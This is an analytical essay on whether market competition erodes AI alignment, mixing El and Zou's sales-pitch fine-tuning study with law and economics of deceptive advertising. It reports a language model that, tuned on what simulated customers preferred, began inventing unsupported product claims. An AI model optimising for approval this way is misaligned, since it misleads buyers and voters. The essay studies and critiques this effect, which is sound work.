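# Does market competition erode AI alignment? The race-to-the-bottom argument and its evidence

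## The argument in outline

According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, competition for customers, votes and attention will make AI systems less honest and less safe. In a race to the bottom, each competitor gains by lowering a standard, so all of them lower it and end up no better placed than before. Here the standard is the AI system's honesty, and the competitors are its deployers, meaning the sellers, campaigns and influencers who use AI to reach an audience.

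*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives a small example from a laboratory experiment. The researchers had a language model write sales pitches for a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. They instructed the model to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". The original model's pitch made no claim about the case's material. After the researchers tuned the model on pitches that simulated customers had preferred, its pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". A version that they also tuned on the customers' comments offered a "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description never mentions silicone. The case may be silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim, and a shopper reading the pitch had no way of knowing that it was unsupported.

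A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers, about eight billion in each of the two models behind El and Zou's main results. The developer, the company that trains the model, sets those numbers by running the program over an enormous body of text and adjusting them so that it predicts the text better.

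Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples. In the simpler of El and Zou's two methods, the model wrote two pitches for the same product, and twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model, each picked a favourite. The researchers kept the pitch that the majority chose and discarded the other. They then adjusted the model's numbers to make pitches like the kept ones more probable. They didn't tell the model what makes a pitch good or remove untrue pitches.

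Optimisation pressure is any process that keeps what scores well on a measure and drops the rest. Fine-tuning is one example, and a shop copying a more successful shop's adverts is another. Small advantages compound over repeated rounds. Suppose that 2% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and that a pitch with an invention beats an honest one 60% of the time. Pitches with inventions then make up about 2.4% of those kept. If the tuned model reproduces that mix and the seller repeats the process ten times, the share reaches about 11%. These numbers are made up and real training is messier, but whether the share rises or falls depends only on which kind of pitch wins more often. If pitches with inventions had lost 60% of the time, ten rounds would have cut their share to about 0.2%.

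Researchers define alignment in several ways, but here it means the degree to which an AI system stays truthful, avoids harm and follows its instructions while pursuing a task. The silicone pitch is a minor lapse in alignment, since an invented material in a watch-case advert is unlikely to hurt anybody. The race-to-the-bottom argument concerns the effects of the same competitive pressure across a whole market.

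### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Deployers can and will tune AI systems to win.
2. What wins an audience includes deception.
3. Tuning amplifies whatever wins, without anyone intending it.
4. Most of the harm falls on people other than the deployer.
5. A deployer who abstains loses ground, so restraint does not last.

Conclusion: alignment erodes across the market.

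The premises are not equally secure. Premise 3 follows almost automatically from premise 2, as the arithmetic above suggests. It is still unclear how strong the effect is, and whether an instruction to be truthful or a developer's earlier safety training limits it.

The "can" in premise 1 is easy to grant. El and Zou used models that anyone can download, and one of their fine-tuning runs took an hour or two on a single processor. But when they tried to tune a model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe, though they met no comparable block on tuning for sales or social media engagement. The "will" is a forecast about behaviour, so the evidence for it has to come from what companies and campaigns have done.

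The argument depends most on premise 2. This premise requires only that some deceptive messages do better than the honest messages they replace, not that lies beat the truth in general. It fails wherever the audience can spot the deception and minds it. Discussing their own simulation, El and Zou concede that real users can bring in outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

Premise 4 relies on what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides to act. In El and Zou's version, the public typically bears the costs of deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the deployer may answer for them only if a court finds it liable.

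Premise 5 is ambiguous because a deployer could either avoid tuning altogether or tune for persuasion and then screen out false claims. If tuned pitches win mostly because they are better written, screening gives up little of their advantage and honest deployers can survive, but if they win because of invented claims, screening gives up much of it. Showing that tuned models both win and deceive more often therefore does not establish premise 5. That would also require measuring how much of the increase in wins disappears when the false claims are removed.

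### Approval and rivalry

Most statements of the argument conflate the claim that optimising for an audience's approval leads to deception with the claim that competition between deployers makes the deception worse.

Only premise 5 requires a competitor. Premises 1 to 4 can all be true of a monopolist, because "winning" in them only means winning people over. Where a town has only one seller of watch cases, customers can still decide not to buy, and an invented selling point still persuades some of them to buy. If that seller tunes a model on whatever sells, the arithmetic is the same as it would be with competitors.

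El and Zou present their result as an effect of market competition, but their training set-up is closer to the monopolist's position than this framing suggests. Both pitches in each training comparison come from the same model, which is trained on the simulated customer's preference between them. No other firm adapts its pitches in response, and the customer has to buy one of the two products.

Competition could add to the damage because a small edge in persuasion is worth more when customers can switch easily, thin profits make it harder for firms to act on their scruples, and firms copy whoever is ahead. It could also reduce the damage, because rivals have a motive to expose lies and cheated customers can switch to another firm. Testing which effect dominates would mean holding the tuning fixed and varying the number of competitors.

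The difference also affects which remedies would work. If seeking approval is enough to produce false claims, a truce or merger between sellers won't stop them, and the remedy has to target the claims themselves. If rivalry causes the false claims, sellers may welcome a rule that binds them all.

### Where the idea comes from

The older sources of the argument are about rivalry. "Race to the bottom" grew out of American corporate law, and accounts of its history usually start with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). Florida had charged shops licence fees that rose with the number of shops in the chain. Thirteen corporations sued, and the Court sided with them. The *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) recounts how the states had come to drop their limits on the size and powers of corporations.

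Brandeis's main illustration was New York. Until 1890 the state capped a business corporation's capital at $5 million. It abolished the cap after companies began to incorporate in New Jersey, where the law was looser. In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's act, on the ground that the company would otherwise get its charter there. New York loosened its law again later that year and revised it once more in 1901. Even so, the seven largest trusts of 1904 were all New Jersey companies. On Brandeis's account, the big industrial states gave up their limits because they thought keeping them alone was futile, not because they thought the limits were bad. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote, which is premise 5 with states in place of deployers.

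In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary accused the states of a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders against managers. His article is a closer source for the modern phrase than Brandeis, whom people often credit with it. As Ahdieh (2012) recounts, Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that state law gives shareholders just what they want, so competition between states produces a race to the top. Winter's argument assumes that shareholders notice what the law does to them and act on it. AI raises much the same question of whether the people affected can see the standard falling.

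The name Moloch comes from Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which took the figure from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In the poem, Moloch, an ancient Carthaginian demon, stands for whatever has made civilisation so grim. Alexander asked who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it, and answered that nobody does. Each person responds sensibly to what the others are doing, and the result is something none of them would have chosen. He called such situations multipolar traps. His general rule, excerpted in *Notes From Moloch*, is that in a contest over one thing, competitors will sooner or later find some other value they can sacrifice to do better at it.

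Alexander's fish farm example, which he took from his own *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (reposted in 2017), illustrates the trap with numbers. A thousand farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms run without filters, each of those earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

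With all the filters on, every farmer earns $700. A farmer who then switches his off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299, while the other 999 farmers lose $1 each. His gain is the same however many others have already switched off, so every farmer with a filter on always has the same incentive to switch it off. Once more than 300 have done so, even the polluters earn less than the original $700, and if everyone does, they all earn nothing. A voluntary pact doesn't help, because a farmer earns the most by being the only one outside it. Alexander's solution is an authority with the power to force the filters on.

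Critics have disputed the assumption of selfishness. The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that outcomes look much better if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the lake example, that may not be enough. If it means that a farmer counts a neighbour's dollar as five cents, he values the harm to the others at about $50, against his own gain of $299. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi attributes the farmers' failure to their inability to punish cheaters, which seems more accurate.

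Alexander's FAQ also gives an example against relying on customers to punish firms. A firm with a million customers, each paying $100 a year, gains $10 million from an act that they all find appalling. A customer who leaves for a rival charging $150 is $50 worse off and costs the firm $100, so 100,000 customers would have to leave together to cancel the gain. But this example covers customers who object on other people's behalf, whereas a customer whom the firm has cheated directly has a private reason to leave even if nobody else does.

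If one owner held all thousand fish farms on the lake, the problem would vanish, because each $300 filter would save that owner $1,000. But in the watch case, the invented silicone would still sell even if one owner held all the shops. El and Zou took their title from Alexander's essay, but a multipolar trap depends on rivalry, so it doesn't support the claim about approval. The fish farmers harm each other, whereas sellers who all embellish their pitches may end up with the same market shares as before and harm their customers instead.

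### Selling, campaigning and posting

Deployers compete for money in shops, votes in elections and attention on social media. The argument's premises are better supported in some of these settings than in others.

A buyer spends her own money and can often check a seller's claims. When the watch case arrives, she can feel whether it is silicone, and she can return it or leave a bad review if it isn't. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for plain physical claims from a seller who wants repeat business. It is more plausible for credence claims, which a buyer cannot check even after buying, such as "clinically tested". Several sellers can also succeed at once, since a good pitch can bring in people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

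In a two-candidate election, every voter who changes sides is one candidate's gain and the other's loss, and a candidate who gets 49% of the vote wins no office. Restraint is therefore most damaging to a competitor here, and premise 5 is most plausible. Voters have little reason to investigate candidates' claims, because a single vote almost never decides the result, and no one can check a promise about the next four years before polling day. A voter who was misled cannot take the vote back. But a campaign, unlike most sellers, faces an opponent and a press corps whose job is partly to catch it lying.

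Posts written for attention have the least demanding judges. A reader pays nothing and can "like" a post in a second, then like a competing one. The platform's ranking software does part of the judging, since it decides who sees the post. It often favours posts that have already drawn reactions, which adds optimisation pressure even if the influencer has tuned nothing. A post is sometimes easy to check, since the news report behind it may be one click away, but the reader gains almost nothing by checking and, unlike a buyer, never receives a product that could disappoint her.

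## Why deployers pay too little of the cost of deception

Premise 4 of the argument is that most of the harm from deception falls on people other than the deployer. The idea comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) gave the classic account of externalities. In one of his examples, a railway's engines throw sparks into the woods beside the track. If the railway doesn't have to compensate the woods' owners, it will run an extra train whenever the fares exceed the fuel and wages, even if they don't also cover the burnt timber. Pigou's general remedy was a tax. A tax equal to the damage makes the railway internalise it, meaning that a cost which used to fall on others now falls on whoever makes the decision.

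A buyer who doesn't know that a selling point is invented can't allow for that when she decides what to pay. The seller therefore doesn't bear her loss, much as the railway doesn't bear the loss of the timber its sparks burn. The cases differ in that the buyer of a watch case agreed to buy it, while the owner of the woods never agreed to anything. Economists would usually call lying to a customer a problem of unequal information and keep the word "externality" for harm to outsiders, but premise 4 requires only that the seller not bear the buyer's loss.

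In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase disputed that the state always has to step in when one party's activity harms another. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher must pay for the damage, he adds the steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him up to $3 not to add it, and he does best to accept if the steer would earn him less than that. The law therefore affects who pays whom, but not the size of the herd.

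Coase noted that this works only when bargaining costs little, and he gave smoke that drifts over a whole district as a case where it doesn't. Bargaining over deceptive selling is even harder, because the customers would have to find one another, agree on who contributes what, and offer the seller money to describe his goods honestly. If each of them stands to lose only a few dollars, even starting to organize would cost a customer more than it saves. Most don't know that the seller misled them, so they don't know there is anything to bargain about. Paying a seller not to lie would also lead other sellers to threaten to lie so that they would be paid too.

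Without a bargain, the deployer weighs only the costs that reach it. Suppose it can deceive a little more or a little less. Let *G* be its extra gain from a little more deception, *p* the chance that an authority catches it, *F* the extra sanction if that happens, and *R* the future custom it expects to lose. The deployer stops where

*G* = *pF* + *R*.

If *H* is the extra harm to everyone else, society would want it to stop where

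*G* = *H*.

When *pF* + *R* is less than *H*, the deployer keeps deceiving past the point where the harm exceeds the gain. Premise 4 is, in effect, that *pF* + *R* falls far short of *H*.

### Two sellers and a fine

An invented example shows how a fine that looks severe can fail to deter deception. Two sellers of watch cases compete for 100 buyers. If one exaggerates, it wins six more sales at a margin of $10 each, so it gains $60 and its rival loses $60. The exaggeration also costs buyers $50, because some of them pay for a feature that isn't there. A regulator has a 2% chance of detecting the exaggeration and would fine the seller $1,000, so the expected fine is $20. For now, the example leaves out any effect on future sales.

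Each seller's expected result, compared with both being honest, is as follows.

| | Rival is honest | Rival exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | $0 | −$60 |
| Seller exaggerates | +$40 | −$20 |

When both sellers exaggerate, their extra sales cancel out, leaving each with an expected fine of $20, and the buyers lose $100. Yet neither seller can do better by being honest alone, because exaggerating leaves a seller $40 better off whatever the other does. A seller that exaggerates makes $40 instead of $0 if its rival is honest, and loses $20 instead of $60 if its rival also exaggerates.

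The $1,000 fine is twenty times what the buyers lose, but it doesn't deter the seller, because at a detection rate of 2% the expected fine is only $20 and the gain from exaggerating is $60. To deter the seller, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $3,000 or keep it at $1,000 and catch more than 6% of exaggerators. Making the seller bear the whole $110 of harm to its rival and the buyers would take a fine of $5,500, which is more than deterrence requires.

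The calculation is the same for a monopolist. If exaggerating persuades six people to buy who would otherwise have bought nothing, the monopolist gains the same $60 against the same expected fine of $20, and only a fine above $3,000 deters it. But competition affects whether sellers have a reason to support such a fine. The two competing sellers would each be $20 better off under a fine that stopped them both from exaggerating, so they have a reason to ask for one, while the monopolist nets an expected $40 by exaggerating and has a reason to lobby against it.

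### Why so little of the cost comes back

In practice *pF* + *R* can fall short of *H* for several reasons, and they don't all apply to the same deployers.

Customers can't punish deception they can't detect. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) analyzed this problem in used cars, but the same reasoning applies to watch cases. Suppose half the cases on sale are worth $30 to a buyer, half are worth $10, and nobody can tell them apart. Buyers will then pay at most $20, the average value. If a good case costs $25 to make, its maker stops producing it, only poor cases remain, and the price falls to $10. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. A deployer whose model invents a claim bears hardly any of that cost, because it consists of a slight fall in what buyers will pay on *any* seller's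 word. Akerlof also pointed to guarantees and brand names as ways to counter the problem. A related device, which researchers have tried out on AI sellers, is the warrant, money that a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if the claim is shown to be false.

Buyers usually discover hidden quality when they use the product, but they can't check a credence claim even then. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" (1973), with the removal of an appendix as one of their examples. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she never learns whether she needed the operation. For such claims, *R* in the formula is close to zero. As the paper's title implies, the optimal amount of fraud isn't zero, since checking every repair and every operation would cost more than the fraud does. AI systems produce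 credence claims as easily as any other kind, and tuning a model on sales may push it towards them, because they never lead to a return or a bad review.

The lower the chance of detection, the larger the fine a regulator needs to deter deception. If the chance in the two-seller example falls from 2% to 0.5%, the deterrent fine rises from $3,000 to $12,000. AI could make detection harder or easier. Rivals, journalists and regulators can all read a newspaper advert, whereas the shopper may be the only person who reads a pitch that a chatbot writes for them. But software can now check claims in bulk. El and Zou found invented claims by having a second model compare each sales pitch with the product description, and a regulator or a rival could do the same with any pitch it can obtain.

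Even when a harm is detected, it may be hard to establish who is responsible. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that over 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide, lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. It says private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product. The report adds that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk, for instance by delaying a release for more testing, may fall behind firms that put speed first. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on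 whether these work in the long run.

Responsibility is also spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders often can't trace a harm to a particular design choice because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. In the watch-case example, a court would have to decide whether the silicone was the fault of the company that trained the original model, the firm that tuned it, or the shop that posted the pitch without reading it. All of this supports the direction of premise 4 but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The report is a synthesis, its claims about incentives are often hedged with "may", and most of it concerns developers, whose incentives can differ from a shop's.

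Some deployers couldn't pay even if a court held them liable. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in an article of that name (1986). A seller in the two-seller example who owns only $2,000 can't lose more than that, however large the fine. At a detection rate of 2%, its expected cost is at most $40, less than the $60 it gains, so no fine will deter it. Shavell showed that such parties take too little care, engage too much in risky activities and have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since it would mostly cover losses they would never have paid. The problem matters more as persuasion gets cheaper, since even a seller with no assets and a storefront it can quickly abandon can do fine-tuning like El and Zou's.

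### The law on deceptive advertising

In the United States, the main prohibition is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision, whether or not the seller intended to mislead. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A seller who had no basis for saying the case was silicone could therefore break the law even if the claim turned out to be true.

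The penalties are much weaker than the prohibition. Under the standard procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes it, the FTC brings a case before an administrative law judge, and if it wins, it gets an order telling the company to stop. To obtain money, it must then sue in federal court under Section 19 of the FTC Act, within three years of the violation, and show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Advertising Law Updates' *What Can You Buy for $46,517?* notes that civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, are not usually available in false advertising cases.

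For decades, the FTC used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act as a shortcut to recover money from companies. The section lets the agency go directly to a federal court for an injunction, and many appeals courts had held that the judge could also order the company to pay money back. The Supreme Court ended this in April 2021, in a case about Scott Tucker, whose companies the FTC had accused of deceptive payday lending. According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a district court had ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion, and the justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) gave it no power to do so. They reasoned that a permanent injunction addresses future conduct, whereas repayment addresses past conduct, and that Congress would hardly have attached conditions to the money available under Section 19 if the FTC could already get the same money without them.

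The Section 19 test is awkward for claims that an AI system invents. Liability under Section 5 doesn't depend on what the seller knew, but the money recoverable under Section 19 depends on what a reasonable person would have known. A shop that tuned a model on sales figures could argue that nobody there had heard of the silicone. A court might answer that a reasonable shop would read its own adverts. But the more pitches a shop generates, the less plausible it is that anyone could read them all, and a test based on knowledge gives deployers a reason not to check.

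Judging by the two-seller example, restoring the shortcut would not make lying unprofitable, though critics of the 2021 ruling sometimes write as if it would. At a 2% chance of detection, an order to hand back the $60 gain costs the exaggerator $1.20 on average. Courts sometimes ordered companies to repay their revenue instead of their profit, but at that detection rate the larger sum would have to be fifty times the gain before it deterred anyone. Refunds help the victims in cases the FTC wins, but they can't do much about the cases it never finds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC was bringing only dozens of Section 13(b) cases a year when it still had the power to recover money.

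Civil penalties, by contrast, can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). A 2% chance of paying that comes to about $1,060, far above the $60 at stake. The FTC can seek these penalties from companies that break an earlier order against them or breach specific rules. Examples in the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) include the rules on "Made in USA" labels and on reviews and testimonials. The FTC has also tried to make penalties available in more cases. In 2021 it sent hundreds of companies notices of practices it had already found unlawful, so that a company that knowingly engaged in them afterward could face penalties immediately.

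Penalties are therefore uneven. If a tuned model writes "soft and flexible silicone" in a shop's own pitch, the shop will usually face no fine for a first offence. If the shop knowingly has the model write the same words as a review by an invented customer, it risks a penalty of up to $53,088. That maximum would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but the government cancelled that year's adjustments because a lapse in federal funding left it without price data for October 2025, according to a notice from the American communications regulator (FCC, 2026).

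Congress has not restored the FTC's 13(b) authority to return money to defrauded consumers through the courts, which the 2021 ruling ended, though the idea has support in both parties. The House passed a bill to restore it in the 2021–2022 Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky. Senator Maria Cantwell introduced her version for the third time in April 2026 (MLex, *US Senate Democrats introduce bill to restore FTC's 13(b) authority*, 2026). At a hearing that month, two Republican FTC commissioners agreed with her on using the courts to return money to defrauded consumers (Weingarten, *Senate bill would boost FTC authority to return money from scams*, 2026). Three House members reintroduced their version in August (MLex Watch, *House members reintroduce consumer protection bill*, 2026).

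In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*, the bill's sponsors put refunds at $11.2 billion in the five years before the ruling and $2 billion in the five years after. The fraud losses that consumers reported rose from $5.8 billion in 2021 to $15.9 billion in 2025. But one case can dominate the refund totals. By 2020, Volkswagen alone had repaid more than $9.5 billion to buyers misled by its "clean diesel" adverts. The rise in reported fraud losses is even weaker evidence of the ruling's effect, since court-ordered refunds were always unlikely to deter outright scammers, many of whom are judgment-proof in Shavell's sense or out of reach abroad.

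The FTC's newest proposal on AI and deception concerns developers and what they sell. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to companies that market AI systems. Its chairman was concerned about "the suppression of accuracy" in those systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026), and opponents call the plan an unconstitutional regulation of speech. The proposal would not change the position of a shop that tunes another company's model to sell watch cases, which remains under ordinary advertising law.

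European Union law is stricter as written. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also bans misleading claims without requiring intent, and it tells member states to set penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, with no exemption for first offences. Courts and authorities can require the trader to prove that a factual claim is accurate, which puts the cost of checking on the party best able to do it. A 2019 amendment gave misled consumers a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. It also requires that, when national authorities act together against an infringement spanning several countries, the maximum fine be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

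Even a fine of 4% of turnover may be smaller than the gain from exaggerating. If the watch cases sell for $25 each, the exaggerating seller makes 56 sales and has a turnover of $1,400, so the fine is $56. That is slightly less than the $60 it gained, and the seller might not be caught at all. Countries may set higher maximums, and a fine on a company with many products could far exceed its gain on one of them. The EU now allows fines for a first offence, but its authorities still have to find the exaggerated claim.

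### Votes and posts

A candidate who lies to voters usually risks no fine. Section 5 covers only commerce, and the FTC has kept to that limit when writing new rules. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, points out that the FTC's 2024 ban on certain impersonations excluded those made in connection with political speech.

The US Constitution would block most attempts to go further. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. A candidate can sue an opponent for defamation, but under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) she must prove that the opponent knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody can sue for defamation over a false claim about crime rates or the budget. Many states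 now restrict deceptive AI-made images and recordings of candidates, but those laws don't cover a false sentence in a tuned campaign message. Europe's rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, require labels that show who paid and limit the targeting of voters, but they don't require the message to be true.

Democracies have largely chosen to set *pF* near zero for political speech because they fear how an incumbent would use the power to fine lies. The fear is reasonable, since the government would decide which statements are lies, and the people running it are among the competitors. That may well be the right choice, but it leaves *R*, the votes a candidate loses when people notice a lie, as the only penalty. The harm is also an externality, because a voter who believes a false promise helps choose a government for everyone, including those who didn't believe it.

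Social media posts fall between commerce and politics. If a brand pays an influencer to praise a watch case, the post is advertising and Section 5 of the FTC Act applies. But an influencer who inflates the death toll in a news story to get more likes isn't selling anything, so the FTC has no case, and readers haven't lost money they could sue to recover. The platform earns advertising revenue from the attention, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects it from being held liable as the publisher of its users' posts.

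In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether its impersonation rule should address platforms' role in scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the notice's objection that platforms profit from optimising adverts for third parties, legitimate or not. According to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*, the agency complains that the platforms' tools let companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". This is close to the approval half of the race-to-the-bottom argument. Software that improves any advert it is given will also improve fraudulent ones, and the platform can profit from that even without competitors.

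The proposal is still at the comment stage and could face a legal challenge. TechFreedom's *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* argues that the statute prohibits it. The proposal also covers only people who pretend to be a business or a government body, so it would not apply to the inflated death toll.

### Reputation, lawsuits and rivals

Even so, the shortfall is small in some markets, because official fines are only one of the penalties for deception. Companies that deceive also lose customers, and they face lawsuits from buyers and complaints from competitors.

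The exaggerating seller in the example cleared $40, but that calculation left out the effect of reputation on repeat business. If each customer would otherwise have made four more purchases at a margin of $10, losing one who feels cheated costs the seller $40 and wipes out the profit. Losing two makes the exaggeration a net loss, even if no regulator acts. Premise 4 is therefore weak for such a seller, as long as its buyers can check the claim.

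This protection depends on the buyer finding out, intending to return and having somewhere better to go. She never finds out whether a credence claim was true. She may not intend to return to an online storefront whose name she has forgotten, and its owner can reopen under another name anyway. If both sellers exaggerate, their disappointed customers may swap sellers, so neither seller shrinks. Economists have modelled at length whether having more sellers strengthens or weakens the discipline of reputation.

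A firm may well lose business by deceiving customers, but during tuning its model learns only from the measure the firm trains it on. El and Zou's simulated customers chose between pitches before any product could arrive, so the training signal did not include returns, bad reviews or lost repeat business. A firm that tunes on clicks or first purchases has the same problem. Its managers have to either notice the damage later and trace it back to the model, or include repeat purchases and complaints in the measure from the start. A careful firm with a good reputation has strong reason to include them, though it would have to wait months for the data.

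Private lawsuits fill part of the gap that the FTC leaves. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but every state has a consumer protection law, and most of these laws let buyers sue. If the $50 of harm in the example falls on the six customers whom the exaggeration won over, each has lost about $8, which nobody would sue over alone. A class action can combine thousands of such losses into a case worth a lawyer's time, and some states set a minimum award per buyer well above such a loss. Class actions are the closest practical equivalent to the bargain among victims that Coase's reasoning calls for. But someone still has to discover the deception, and many companies' terms of service now require individual arbitration and rule out class actions.

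Competitors are better placed than anyone to discover deception, because they know the product and lose sales when a rival lies about it. Under the federal Lanham Act, an American company can sue a competitor over false advertising and win the competitor's profits or up to three times its own losses. A lawsuit costs far more than the $60 in the example, so this works mainly between large companies. The advertising industry's National Advertising Division offers a cheaper hearing, but it can't force anyone to comply. Germany relies heavily on competitors and trade associations to enforce its law on unfair advertising.

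Competition reduces deception in this respect, since a monopolist has no competitor to report it. But a seller who also exaggerates will hesitate to invite scrutiny, and rivals have no reason to object to a claim that draws in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. Election opponents have the strongest motive to expose a lie, but unless it defames them, they can only answer it and hope that the voters who heard the lie also hear the reply.

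## Economic theory on whether more competition means less honesty

Economists have no general answer to whether competition makes sellers less honest. Individual models give clear answers, but each depends on an assumption about costs, prices or what buyers know. Applying these models to AI requires asking which assumptions fit a deployer that uses AI to persuade people.

### Scruples and thin margins

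Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treats ethical conduct as something a business owner values and buys by giving up income. As with most things people buy, he buys less of it when his income falls. If a rival finds an unethical way to cut costs and lowers its price, the owner has to lower his price too, and his income drops. He then behaves less ethically, and in the extreme case he must copy the rival or close.

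One of Shleifer's examples is bribery at customs. An importer who bribes an official to overlook a tariff can undercut one who pays the tariff, so competition spreads this kind of bribe. But a bribe that an official demands on top of the normal fee for a permit raises the firm's costs. Paying it doesn't help the firm undercut rivals, and the firm has good reason to report the official.

Shleifer's example closest to deception is the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply and use their overvalued shares to buy other companies. A company that reported its earnings honestly might be taken over before investors learned which companies had exaggerated. Shleifer therefore doubts the common argument that markets punish such conduct in the long run.

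The watch-case seller fits this model if it ships cheap plastic and calls it silicone, because saving on materials lets it charge less. The reasoning also extends to an invented selling point that saves nothing but wins sales, since losing customers lowers a rival's income too. In both cases, competition can erode an owner's honesty only if the owner valued honesty to begin with.

Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run. He argues that competition makes countries richer, and that richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement. That may be right about child labour over several generations, but it would do little to protect a standard that could slip within a year.

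The mechanism is strongest when competition leaves owners nothing to spare. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, disputes that this is normal. The follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the thing people compete over. But people still have plenty they value, so competition must be imperfect. Most competitors have some slack, meaning room to do things that don't help them win. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, which summarises the reply, adds that conditions change too often for anyone to settle on an optimal strategy.

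This is a good answer to the claim that competition must eliminate every other value, but it doesn't establish how much slack there is or whether it is shrinking. A shop with loyal customers has some slack. For AI companies, cheap model tuning could reduce it if rivals can quickly copy whatever sells. Slack also permits honesty without guaranteeing it, since a monopolist that could be honest and stay profitable may still choose dishonesty to earn more.

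### Cutting the price instead of the standard

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find that under fairly broad conditions, the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically firms behave.

Suppose a false claim about silicone makes a watch case seem worth $2 more to each buyer. A seller that drops the claim can keep all its customers by cutting the price by $2, so honesty costs it $2 per sale. However many rivals it has, the seller will be honest if it would pay more than $2 to avoid misleading a customer.

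Fiercer competition does make buyers readier to leave, so a seller that becomes honest without cutting its price loses more of them. But competition has also reduced the profit on each sale, so each lost customer matters less. Losing 6 customers at a margin of $10 costs $60, and so does losing 20 customers at a margin of $3. In the model these two effects cancel exactly. The seller chooses the level of honesty *a* at which

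*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

The left side is the value the seller puts on being slightly more honest with one customer. On the right, *c*′ is the extra production cost of that honesty and *φ*′ is the price cut needed to keep the customer. The number of rivals doesn't appear on either side.

The result assumes that sellers can change their prices freely, and that both the cost of behaving well and the seller's concern about the harm grow in proportion to sales. Concern does not grow this way for a seller who objects to lying itself, however many people hear the lie. As that seller's business grows, the profit from lying rises but the guilt stays the same. Competition then reduces honesty if it makes each firm larger, but can increase honesty if new entrants make each firm smaller.

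Dewatripont and Tirole developed the model partly to test the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." They build the excuse into the model by assuming that a seller cares about the harm done by the whole industry, so losing a customer to an equally dishonest rival prevents no harm. The result still holds, because the excuse holds only if an honest seller loses the sale, and a seller who can cut its price can avoid that.

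Firms can still be dishonest under this result, since a seller with no scruples makes the false claim whether it is a monopolist or has fifty rivals. The result therefore fits the view that seeking an audience's approval is enough to produce deception. It counts against premise 5, that a deployer who abstains loses ground, because the deployer can avoid this by charging less.

There are two important exceptions. The first is when prices are fixed, as taxi fares and doctors' fees are in some countries. A seller that can't offer a discount can compete only by being less truthful, so more competition means less honesty. The excuse is also stronger here, because an honest seller does lose customers, and letting them go does less good the more dishonest its rivals are.

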